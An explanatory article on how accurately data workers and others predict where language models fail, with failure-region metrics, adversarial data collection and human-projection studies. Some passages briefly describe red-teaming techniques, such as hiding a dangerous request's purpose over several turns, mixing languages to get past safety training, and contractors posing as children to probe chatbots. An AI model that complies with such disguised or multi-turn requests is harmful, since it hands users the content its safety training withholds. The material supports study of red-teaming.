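# How accurate are data workers' folk theories of model failure, and what do they do to training data?

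## What is a folk theory of model failure, and how is its accuracy measured?

A folk theory of model failure is an informal, often unstated belief about which inputs an AI model will get wrong and why. For example, someone may believe that chatbots make mistakes in long multiplication, or that they accept any false assumption in a question. These beliefs matter most among data workers, people paid to write, label or judge examples for an AI model, because part of their job is to find questions the model cannot yet answer, which means deciding what to try. Accurate beliefs can lead developers to real weaknesses, but beliefs that are wrong, or correct but narrow, may fill the training data with one kind of mistake and leave out the rest. Few studies have tested contracted data workers' beliefs directly. Most of the evidence comes from lay users, students, researchers and crowdworkers (people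 who do short paid tasks online), often working with models that are now old.

The data workforce is large, and its tasks vary. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Some data workers are annotators, who write or label examples by following instructions. Others are red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave or make mistakes so that its developer can measure or fix the fault. One person may do both. A worker on Google's Gemini and other projects mostly compared pairs of answers and only occasionally had to "stump" the model, according to a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Other jobs are almost entirely red-teaming. For a November 2025 start, Uber AI Solutions, a marketplace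 for freelance AI work, sought contractors to write questions about videos that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would fail to answer correctly.

The term "folk theory" came to AI from research on social media feeds, whose owners say little about how they choose posts. Eslami and colleagues (2016), in *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, interviewed 40 Facebook users about how the site selects posts and drew 10 folk theories from the interviews. Some users thought the feed favoured accounts they had engaged with, and one theory was that the selection was random. Users made plans based on these theories. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, defined folk theories broadly as intuitive, informal theories that people use to explain what a technology does or what its effects will be, and that guide how they behave towards it. A folk theory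 doesn't have to be true to fit this definition, and the 102,827 tweets they analysed were about a change to Twitter's timeline that a news article had wrongly announced.

People judge a folk theory mainly by whether it helps them reach a goal. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018), a study based on 28 interviews, calls such a theory "good enough". A data worker's goal is a prompt that makes the model fail, so a theory can help the worker even if its explanation is wrong. People also keep several competing theories at once. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) suggests that they do this because they remain uncertain, and afterwards choose whichever theory fits what happened. Anyone scoring a folk theory therefore has to record it before the model answers.

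Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes the style of explanation, not the speaker's expertise. An engineer's hunch also counts as a folk theory. Lin's six misconceptions concern what language models are in general, whereas a folk theory of failure has to identify which inputs go wrong.

### From a guess to the training set

Adversarial data collection asks people to write inputs that a given model, the target model, gets wrong. Outlier's *Get paid to write the operations problems AI still can't solve*, a 2026 job advertisement from a data-work platform, describes the steps. The worker designs a realistic problem, then writes a verified solution and a script that can check whether an AI's output is correct. The worker then tests the problem on leading models, including Claude and GPT, to make sure they struggle with it, and revises the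 material based on the results. The job pays up to $360 per task, plus incentives.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that AI laboratories sometimes want only tasks their models cannot complete, known as "stumpers". One worker found that coming up with such tasks sounded easy but was really hard. Models fail in odd places, and the article mentions some that can answer advanced physics questions but tell a traveller to change between two rail lines that never meet.

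Suppose a worker has seen that mistake, and an anonymous client asks for realistic questions with one checkable answer that current models get wrong. The worker guesses that models fail whenever an answer depends on how places physically connect, and writes a prompt asking for the quickest route between two suburban stations with a single change. The model replies, without hedging, that the traveller should change at a station only one of the lines serves. This is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. The worker compares the model's route with the correct one, records a failure and submits the question with the right answer. Reviewers may check the verdict. If it stands, the worker earns a bonus and the question enters the training set.

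The laboratory can then use that set for fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. As Lin explains, fine-tuning changes the same internal numbers that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a separate filter that can be removed.

The worker first guesses where the model will fail when picking a subject. The client's request did not mention railways, and another worker might have tried tax law. The worker guesses again each time the model gets a draft right, when deciding whether to make the rail network more tangled or give up on routes altogether. Outlier lists a problem, a solution and a checking script as the items the worker must produce, but not a statement of why the worker expected the model to fail. A developer who wants to know the reason has to infer it from the railway question.

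Wallace and colleagues (2021) ran a smaller, public version of this process in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Crowdworkers read a short text and wrote ten sentences that either followed from it or did not. After each sentence, they saw what a live model predicted. They earned a bonus only if the sentence fooled the model and then passed a check in which at least three workers labelled every example. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all the data collected so far and used the new version in the next round. A worker's belief about what fooled the model could therefore be accurate in one round and wrong in the next.

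### Hit rate, lift and coverage

To score a belief, one first has to turn it into a rule that gives a yes or no for any input. "Models get confused by maps" is too vague, but "The answer depends on whether two lines share a station" is roughly specific enough. In a collection of questions, those that get a yes form a group. One then marks the model's answers to the whole collection. If the model errs more often inside the group than it does overall, the group is a failure region.

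Four measures follow from these counts:

- Hit rate = errors in the group ÷ all questions in the group
- Lift = hit rate ÷ the model's overall error rate
- Coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors
- Error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

Coverage and error ratio come from *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), a study of which failure patterns are worth teaching to users. If G is the group, W is the set of questions the model gets wrong and C is the set it gets right, then coverage is |G ∩ W| / |W| and the error ratio is |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|, where vertical bars mean "the number of".

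For example, a model might get 500 of 10,000 questions wrong, and a theory might pick out 1,000 of the 10,000 questions, including 150 that the model gets wrong.

| | Errors | Correct answers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the group | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Outside the group | 350 | 8,650 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is 150/1,000, or 15%. The overall error rate is 5%, so the lift is 3. Coverage is 150/500, or 30%, and the error ratio is 150/850, about 0.18. Questions in the group are three times as risky as the average question, so it seems too harsh to treat the theory as predicting failure on every one of them and call it wrong 85% of the time. But most of the model's errors, 350 of 500, lie outside the group, and a training set that followed this theory alone would contain no examples of them.

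Coverage equals lift multiplied by the group's share of all questions (here 3 × 10% = 30%), which limits the coverage of narrow theories. If a theory picks out only 100 questions and the model gets all of them wrong, its lift is 20, the highest possible for a model with a 5% error rate, but its coverage is only 20%. A theory that amounts to "hard questions" might pick out 6,000 questions containing 400 of the errors, for a coverage of 80% but a lift of only 1.3. Stringham and colleagues similarly warn that a group called "complex problem solving" might include many errors along with a great many correct answers.

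Which theory is better depends on its purpose. A worker who needs one failing prompt before the end of a shift should prefer the narrow theory. A developer who wants to repair the model needs coverage, which probably requires many theories. Two theories that each cover 30% of the errors may together cover anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how much they overlap.

The error ratio is a restatement of the hit rate (divide the hit rate by one minus itself), so it also ignores how often the model errs elsewhere. Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5, which means at least one error in every three questions. The theory in the table would fall well short of this threshold despite its lift of 3. The researchers accept that the right threshold depends on the stakes, and that in medical diagnosis one error in four might already deserve a warning. On the mathematics questions in MMLU,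 a multiple-choice benchmark, every subject reached the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. A theory that said "mathematics" would have had 100% coverage of that set but a lift of exactly 1, so it would not have helped find the errors within it. The ratio is also undefined when a group contains no correct answers. The researchers left out one school topic on which accuracy was 0%, because it would have skewed the analysis.

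Their results include a real case of a true pattern that misses most failures. MathCAMPS is a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted under 49 educational standards, each describing a particular skill. For GPT-4o, another older OpenAI model, a single standard passed the 0.5 threshold, and it held 11.2% of the model's errors. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five standards passed and together held 37.6%. These groups came from the dataset's own labels and not from anybody's beliefs, so the figures show roughly what a well-informed person could manage with a theory phrased in terms of school topics. Someone who correctly named GPT-4o's one bad topic would have missed almost nine errors in ten. GPT-4o's other errors may of course have clustered in some way that the labels do not follow. (The researchers also tested whether people can learn such patterns.)

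All these measures depend on which set of questions is used. School mathematics problems rarely involve railway routes, so the worker's theory about connected places would score badly on them however good it is. Coverage also leaves out any kind of error that does not occur in the set.

### Why the fooling rate is a different thing

In adversarial data collection, the fooling rate is the share of written examples that the target model gets wrong. This differs from a hit rate, which requires a fair sample of the questions a theory picks out. Writers don't provide a fair sample because they skip questions they expect the model to answer correctly. Under instructions like Outlier's, they also keep revising a question until the models struggle with it.

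If two workers each try fresh questions on the model in the table until one fails, the number of attempts will depend on their theories. A worker who holds the theory with the 15% hit rate and draws questions from that group will need about 7 attempts on average. A worker with no theory, who finds errors at the base rate of 5%, will need 20. If each then submits only the failing question, both have a fooling rate of 100%, and the difference between them shows only in the drafts they discarded.

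Measuring time can recover some of that difference. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo et al., 2021) reports the time per validated model-fooling example, which includes time spent on failed attempts. But this measure also reflects other factors, such as help from AI. Some annotators in the study could press a button to have another AI model suggest a question. Contractors may get such help unofficially. 科技迷M reports that a retail expert, whose time allowance per task had shrunk from 8 hours to 3½, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a prompt so that they could not answer it. It would be odd to credit the fooling rate of the resulting prompts to the expert's own beliefs.

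Writers also learn about the model as they go. Wallace and colleagues asked for ten sentences per text to help writers understand the model better, and this led to harder examples. A fooling rate for the whole session therefore reflects both the beliefs writers started with and the ones they picked up during it.

A fooling rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 40% of a worker's questions fool the model, the worker's theory may be good, or the model may be bad at whatever people write in that setting. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA (both language models from before the chatbot era) or with no model present. Everyone received the same base pay, and those writing against a model earned an extra $0.15 for each question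 that fooled it. This design can show the effect of the adversarial set-up, but it can't isolate the effect of a worker's belief, since workers in all the groups presumably arrived with beliefs of their own. Isolating that effect would require the same people to write both questions of the kind they expect to fool the model and questions of other kinds.

How often a worker fools a model also depends on the model. A linguistics expert found three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 could not do, but only one or two that its successor, GPT-5, could not do, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. This is one person's account, but the expert presumably knew no less linguistics than before. When workers fool a model less often, their theory may be out of date, or it may still identify the model's weakest area while the whole model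 has improved. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the lift, which cannot be calculated from the expert's weekly tally.

A sound reply may be recorded as a failure if the question is ambiguous or the writer's "correct" answer is wrong. Bartolo and colleagues use a validated model error rate, which counts only valid questions that the model got wrong. Kaushik and colleagues had a separate group of workers check about 20% of the questions. Human checks can also be unreliable. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who rated answers at random or deliberately chose the worst. One contractor's behaviour is little evidence about other workers, but it shows that recorded judgements are not always honest.

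Even honest mistakes in the answer key can account for a large share of recorded failures when the model is good. If the key is wrong for 3% of the 10,000 questions, spread evenly, 285 of the model's 9,500 correct answers will be recorded as failures. The 500 real errors bring the total to 785 (assuming that none happens to match a faulty key), so more than a third of the recorded failures are false. For a better model that errs on only 100 questions, the same key would make about three quarters of the recorded failures false.

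Mistakes in the answer key are also unlikely to be spread evenly. They are probably more common where questions are hard to write or facts are hard to check, which is often where a worker expects the model to fail. The worker's theory then appears to have a high hit rate because the worker and the key share the same error. For example, if both rely on an out-of-date rail map, correct answers to railway questions will be marked wrong, and the model will seem to fail at those questions more often than it does.

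## What do data workers believe about where models fail, and where do the beliefs come from?

Recorded beliefs about where models fail come in three kinds. Some are about topics, such as obscure facts or arithmetic. Others are about the length, wording or language of a prompt. The rest are about why models fail, for example that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Most of the recorded beliefs come from students and from researchers who build red-teaming datasets, not from contracted data workers.

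Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, surveyed 63 senior computer engineering students at one university in autumn 2025. They asked the students to give examples of hallucination and to explain how they recognised it and why they thought it happened. The questions were about large language models in general, although some answers mention ChatGPT. The students wrote their answers online and could look things up first, and at least one did.

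*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the researchers' beliefs. It reports interviews with 22 people who had experience of red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. All had a background in computer science, and fifteen were doctoral students. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. One participant said the field was about a year and a half old, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so some of the views probably date from 2024. The study left out work on mathematics and code, and its participants mostly wanted to make models say harmful things rather than false ones.

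### Topics

The students complained most often about wrong or non-existent citations, which made up nearly a quarter of 87 comments describing what had gone wrong. Invented information came second. When students named a subject, it was usually computer engineering or a related subject such as programming or mathematics. About a quarter of the comments on subject matter were about general information or specific, unfamiliar topics.

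This list may reflect which errors students notice more than which errors models make. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that citations and invented facts dominate because they are easy to check, while subtle flaws in reasoning go unnoticed. Suppose a student asks 100 programming questions, gets 10 wrong answers and notices 8 of them because the code does not run. The same student asks 100 history questions, gets 20 wrong answers and notices 2. Programming will look four times as risky as history when it is half as risky. Contractors probably have the same bias in their beliefs about topics, since they earn money for a failure only if they can show that the answer is wrong.

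The topics in a dataset also don't reliably show what its maker believed about the model. One participant interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had collected mostly prompts about illegal activity, because it seemed "most important and most straightforward", and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. This participant ranked the topics by how bad a failure would be, and may have had no opinion about which a model was more likely to get wrong.

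### Form

About 4% of the students' 152 comments on their experiences blamed the prompt for being too long, incomplete or not specific enough. Elsewhere in the survey, students wrote that a model loses track when a chat goes on too long. One thought that hallucination happens "when tokens get very large". Tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes, and Shoufan and Esmaeil class the remark as a misconception. But the student may have meant that long inputs cause trouble, which is a reasonable idea and can lead someone to the right prompts even when the explanation is muddled. They also cite Shuvo and colleagues (2024) for a fall in performance from 72% to 31% on extended reasoning tasks.

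Students also used the form of an answer as a warning sign. Nearly a fifth of the comments about spotting hallucinations by eye mentioned answers that were trivial, too long, too detailed, too general or off the point. These signs help a reader who already has the answer, but a prompt writer has to decide what to ask before seeing it. The writer would need to turn the signs into a guess about questions, perhaps that questions inviting long explanations go wrong more often.

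Language came up mainly among the researchers. One participant said that a model that is safe in a single language can still fail when each phrase of a sentence is in a different language. Another had asked in English and Chinese whether long phone use harms eyesight. The English answer was a harsh warning of inevitable damage, while the Chinese answer was not to worry. A third said that a chatbot can speak many languages without knowing their cultures, since calling something "a good question" sounds normal in English but strange in Korean.

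Several participants also believed that conversations are riskier than single messages, because a model that refuses an openly dangerous request may comply if the writer hides the purpose and approaches it over several turns. Yet 19 of the 22 worked only on single-turn prompts, meaning one message and one reply. This count may be slightly off, since one of the 19 mentioned a paper on conversational red-teaming. Single messages are presumably cheaper to produce and easier to score. People who know of a weakness do not always write prompts for it, and anyone inferring these participants' beliefs from their datasets would miss this one.

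### Causes

Fifty-two of the 63 students gave a reason why models hallucinate, nine of them with some doubt. Most pointed to the way models generate text. In over 40% of the comments about text generation, students said that models predict the next word from statistical patterns, which is broadly correct. Several students thought that a model has to answer whether or not it knows, and one wrote that models "don't know how to say 'i don't know'". Students blamed the training data in 20 comments, and in half of those they blamed gaps in it. Some students imagined a database that the model searches for the closest match, and others suspected an ordinary bug.

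Lin discusses a belief similar to the database belief, that a language model is a giant look-up table whose output is copied text. It is one of the six misconceptions. The others are that models are just autocomplete, that they produce the average of the internet, that they remember everything about a user (or nothing), that fine-tuning is a removable filter, and that models either think like humans or understand nothing at all. Each has some truth. For example, models do reproduce passages from their training data, especially famous ones and boilerplate, but most of their output recombines patterns from many sources.

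Lin's paper is conceptual and has no data on how many people hold each belief. It cites user studies in which people confused generating text with searching for it, and focus-group work by Li, Kim and Lou (2026), who reconstructed laypeople's folk theories of AI chatbots and showed how those theories shape people's interactions with the chatbots.

None of these explanations alone identifies particular questions. The table below shows how each belief would guide someone choosing prompts. These are inferences from the beliefs, and the students were not asked to make them.

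| Belief about the cause | Questions that should fail | Questions that should be safe |
|---|---|---|
| The model searches a database | Facts the database lacks | Well-documented facts |
| The model copies its training text | Problems nobody has published | Famous passages and standard exercises |
| The model cannot say "I don't know" | Questions with no known answer | Questions within its knowledge |
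| The model predicts likely words | Questions whose correct answer is an unusual one | Questions whose usual answer is correct |
| The user wrote a poor prompt | Vague or incomplete requests | Clear and complete requests |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Someone who holds the database theory has a fair reason to test obscure facts but none to test well-known ones. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite Kalai and colleagues (2025) for the finding that models can make factual errors even about information well represented in their training data. A worker who holds the theory could therefore keep finding failures that seem to confirm it and never try the questions that would show it is incomplete.

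The beliefs also depend on which product a person has in mind. A model with no outside sources has no database to search, but a chatbot connected to a search engine does look things up. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, giving GPT-4 retrieved material improved its accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%, according to figures Lin cites. The same theory about obscure facts could therefore be right often about the bare model and much less often about the finished product. The student who had never seen GPT admit to having no answer was likewise generalising from particular versions of it, because developers can train a model to abstain, which means saying that it does not know instead of answering.

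### Searching for failures or sorting them

These particular beliefs rest on a more general one about what a failure is. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that 20 of their 22 participants treated red-teaming as a search. They believed that failures were scattered through an enormous space of possible prompts, and that their job was to find as many different ones as possible. One participant described the space as "all combinations of the possible text", which nobody could work through. The other two treated red-teaming as classification. One looked for replies that contradicted earlier ones, and the other for hate speech, so both knew beforehand what a failure would look like.

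The two views lead to different measures of success. Searchers count the share of attacks that work, and they also want varied prompts with wide coverage, meaning prompts that reach much of the space of possible questions. That differs from coverage as defined earlier, the share of the model's errors that a theory picks out. Ten thousand prompts spread evenly over every subject might reach most of the space and still find few of the errors, if the errors cluster in areas that get only a few prompts. The classifiers used measures such as the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are really harmful with the share of harmful items that were flagged. This score needs labels fixed in advance, so it can't count failures that fall outside them.

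The researchers attribute this split to training. They link the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and the classification view to the study of language processing. This is hard to accept as the full explanation given their table of participants. Only four people described their expertise as machine learning or reinforcement learning, too few to account for the 20 who held the search view, and 14 listed language models or language processing, yet only two held the classification view. It seems at least as likely that the search view had become the usual one in the field and that newcomers picked it up whatever they had studied.

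None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, though one had worked with biologists on drug discovery. Another admitted that only professionals can judge some answers, such as those about toxic chemicals. Without expert help, a red-teamer can see that a model has complied with a dangerous request but may not know whether the answer is correct. One participant said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training). Some of the instructions a model gives are inaccurate or made up. Such an answer could be recorded as a successful attack without anyone noting that it was also a hallucination.

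### Whose theory is it?

A worker may be acting on someone else's theory. In the railway example, the worker came up with the idea about connected places, but it would have been the client's idea if the client had asked for railway questions. Workers receive an assigned theory through instructions, a list of categories to fill, or examples to imitate.

How much the client assigns varies a great deal. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, describe an early Anthropic project in which several hundred untrained crowdworkers were told to "make the AI behave badly". This left the workers to decide what counted as bad behaviour and how to bring it about. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues for the finding that data workers who curate red-teaming prompts must make judgement calls without clear guidance or support.

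A project for Meta is near the other extreme. WIRED found that hundreds of contractors had posed as teenagers to test rival companies' chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. The contractors, managed by a firm called Covalen, set up accounts for invented under-18s, sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and logged the replies in spreadsheets. One round, finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED reviewed a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about self-harm and hundreds about eating disorders, many written as if by a child in crisis.

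The disguise was plainly the client's idea, and the choice of subjects probably was too. It is less clear who worded the prompts. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026), a Chinese account of the same WIRED report, quotes a contractor who said that everyone they knew on the project was shocked by some of the texts they had to test. This suggests that somebody else had written at least some of them. But it also describes contractors writing prompts themselves in English, French and Spanish. Those contractors would be following the client's theory about which subjects to raise, and perhaps their own about how to phrase them.

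Meta may not have had a theory of failure at all. It called the work a responsible, industry-standard way of testing and benchmarking chatbots, and a company that only wants to compare products might choose subjects on which failure would be serious, even if it didn't expect any failures. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, reviewed a sample of the prompts and disagreed that the work was "industry standard", partly because of the accounts posing as children. Meta also said it does not use competitor benchmarking to train its own models. If so, the prompts are evidence about how clients assign beliefs to workers, but not an example of those beliefs reaching training data.

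Researchers who reuse a dataset also work from someone else's theory of where models fail, though nobody instructs them to. Two of the participants interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues drew harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used test set, and another used BeaverTails, whose malicious questions fall into 14 categories of harm. The participant who used BeaverTails found that it contained fewer distinct harmful actions than it seemed to, because most were rewordings of one another. Participants rarely challenged the categories they had inherited, but one, for example, removed 100 copyright prompts from another test set, HarmBench, because the labels did not match his understanding of copyright.

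People who start from scratch also filter what they collect. One participant's team, building a dataset of prompts about social stigmas, asked people for examples and read papers on the subject. The team then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Anyone who reuses the dataset will also be relying on that judgement, and may not know the team made it.

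Clients' theories can be as informal as workers'. Gillespie and colleagues, in an essay based on general observation rather than a particular study, quote OpenAI as starting its red-teaming from "an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusting from there. They add that early red teams had to invent their own lists of harms. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design sensitive tasks for crowdworkers and found that they relied on personal assumptions about how much harm was too much. The interviews were about when to warn workers of upsetting material, so they don't show how designers choose prompts, but they make it doubtful that an instruction rests on better evidence just because it comes from the client.

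A researcher who mixes up the two kinds of theory when measuring accuracy will attribute results to the wrong one. If 500 workers follow one brief and their prompts fail to fool the model, that is one failed theory, not 500. The workers may privately have expected the brief to fail. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them beforehand, with separate questions about the assigned subject and their own wording.

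### Where the beliefs come from

Some of these beliefs come from workers' instructions. A worker who spends weeks filling a client's categories with examples may come to think that models fail in those categories. Other beliefs come from the target model's replies, which many writers see as they work. These replies are the most direct evidence a worker can get, but a single trial is easy to misread. Participants interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reported techniques that worked on some models but not others, or that worked once and then stopped.

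Chance alone can convince a worker of a false theory about where a model fails. Suppose a model errs on 5% of questions, and a worker tries ten ideas for making it fail, once each. Even if none of the ideas makes failure more likely, the probability that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The worker may then adopt that idea as a theory. Using it on new questions would soon expose the mistake, provided the worker remembers the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.

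Data workers pick up some beliefs from forums and colleagues, after somebody else has tried them out. One of the 22 participants became interested in red-teaming after seeing Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another had watched anonymous users discuss how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and then collected the discussions as data. Forums draw on far more attempts than any one person could make. But people mostly post what worked, so a reader who sees ten successful tricks cannot tell whether each took two attempts or two hundred. The influence of academic colleagues is less obvious. One participant chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made for a fair comparison with those papers but also kept researchers studying the same data.

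Published failures influence companies in a similar way. Gillespie and colleagues argue that user complaints and critical press coverage have driven AI red-teaming, as they earlier drove content moderation on social media. The two fields have strikingly similar lists of concerns, both of which include hate speech, graphic violence, self-harm and misinformation. Some of that overlap is reasonable, because the same subjects can hurt people in either setting. But companies may also have taken a list of ways people misbehave online and used it to look for ways models fail. A model's stranger mistakes, such as the one about railway lines, don't obviously fit on that list.

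People also reason from what they find hard. A student in the survey by Shoufan and Esmaeil called it "quite astonishing for such a simple mistake to be done by an AI", which assumes that a machine that can do difficult things can also do easy ones. Another guessed that a failed question was "out of its expertise", as one might say of a human specialist. This analogy is a natural starting point for expert contractors, who know which problems trip up junior colleagues, and it may be right for some of those problems. But people who rely on it have no reason to test anything a competent person would find easy, so they would never have found the railway mistake.

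## How well can people in general predict which questions a model will get wrong?

People's sense of how hard a question is gives them a rough idea of where a model will fail, but it doesn't reliably predict individual errors. It also leads them to conclude too much from a single mistake.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of its answer to another. They recruited English speakers on Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 57 tasks in MMLU and 22 in BIG-Bench Hard,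 a collection meant to be difficult for language models.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those. BERT eventually did this fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern, whether or not they are correct. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates more often than a right one (46% of the time against 32%). Among the participants who gave reasons, one imagined "a database of regular and already answered questions", much as some of the computer engineering students did.

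The researchers then compared these expectations with the real answers of eight models. For each question, they used the score

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right. The weight α sets how much errors matter. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. The researchers divided the average score by the highest possible one, so that perfect foresight would score 1.

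At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). At the 99% threshold the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models. They illustrate this with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly give the first model only arithmetic but assume the second can do all of mathematics. The second model then makes more errors in use, although it is at least as good on every question. Llama-2 70B showed a similar gap in ability when it tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one.

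The reversal is small and rests on limited evidence. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the strictest threshold, and the scores came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. No participants had judged those particular answers, so the researchers used BERT to estimate what people would expect. GPT-4 also came last under a second scoring rule, but that rule used the same estimates. The researchers also adjusted the score for the number of errors, so a model that rarely errs can score badly while doing less damage overall.

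The low scores for every model seem more important than the models' ranking. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on questions that the model gets wrong, which are the ones someone looking for failures needs to suspect. A score of about 0.38 means that people, on average, gave the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

People do better when they are judging other people. In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues used only high school chemistry and logic questions and did not tell participants whether an answer came from a person or an AI system. Participants' confidence matched the people's accuracy more closely than the models'. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that participants were applying a skill they had learned from judging other people.

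### Why an easy mistake counts for so much

Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). They tested one form of it, the belief that questions that are hard for people are also hard for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of online participants who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the participants. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, and it failed about a fifth of the questions whether people found them easy or hard.

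Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that more people fail. The researchers paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a question rose by 10 percentage points, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have known that ChatGPT was different from people, but they underestimated the difference by about half.

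The researchers describe this with a simple formula:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

λ runs from 0, for someone who does not project at all, to 1, for someone who assumes that AI difficulty and human difficulty are the same. A further assumption is that people think of performance in terms of general ability, so they treat each answer as evidence of how able the model is.

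For example, a person might think a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong solvers get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak solvers get 80% and 30%. After one error on a hard question, the chance that the solver is strong drops from 50% to 36%. After one error on an easy question, it drops from 50% to 9%, because weak solvers make such errors ten times as often. This reasoning is sound for a human student, but ChatGPT failed easy and hard questions at the same rate, so an error on an easy question should not have lowered anyone's opinion of it more than an error on a hard one. In the experiment, participants lowered their estimates more after errors on easy questions than after errors on hard ones, and raised them more after correct answers to hard questions than to easy ones.

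Repeated feedback did not correct this. In another experiment, participants gave 60 questions, one at a time, to either a person or an AI system and saw each result. People solved 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to use the AI only for the hard questions. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended up choosing the best plan and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the same system was presented as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Each group had fewer than 60 people. Still, contractors who test models through a chat window may be working in conditions closer to the chatbot version, where fewer participants chose the best plan.

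Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed current and expecting parents real answers that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable the misunderstanding was. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one or, less reasonably, which baby food is best. Of the parents who saw the less reasonable errors, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strangeness of an error was a poor sign of how often the chatbot erred.

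Other studies have found similar habits. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they were not. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026), He, Shorrer and Xia asked people to predict GPT-4o's choices in economic problems, such as how much risk to take. The average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's, and individual participants' predictions leaned towards their own choices. Participants with more experience of such systems were no more accurate. Because these problems had no right answers, the study is evidence that people project their own choices onto AI, but it doesn't measure how well they predict factual errors.

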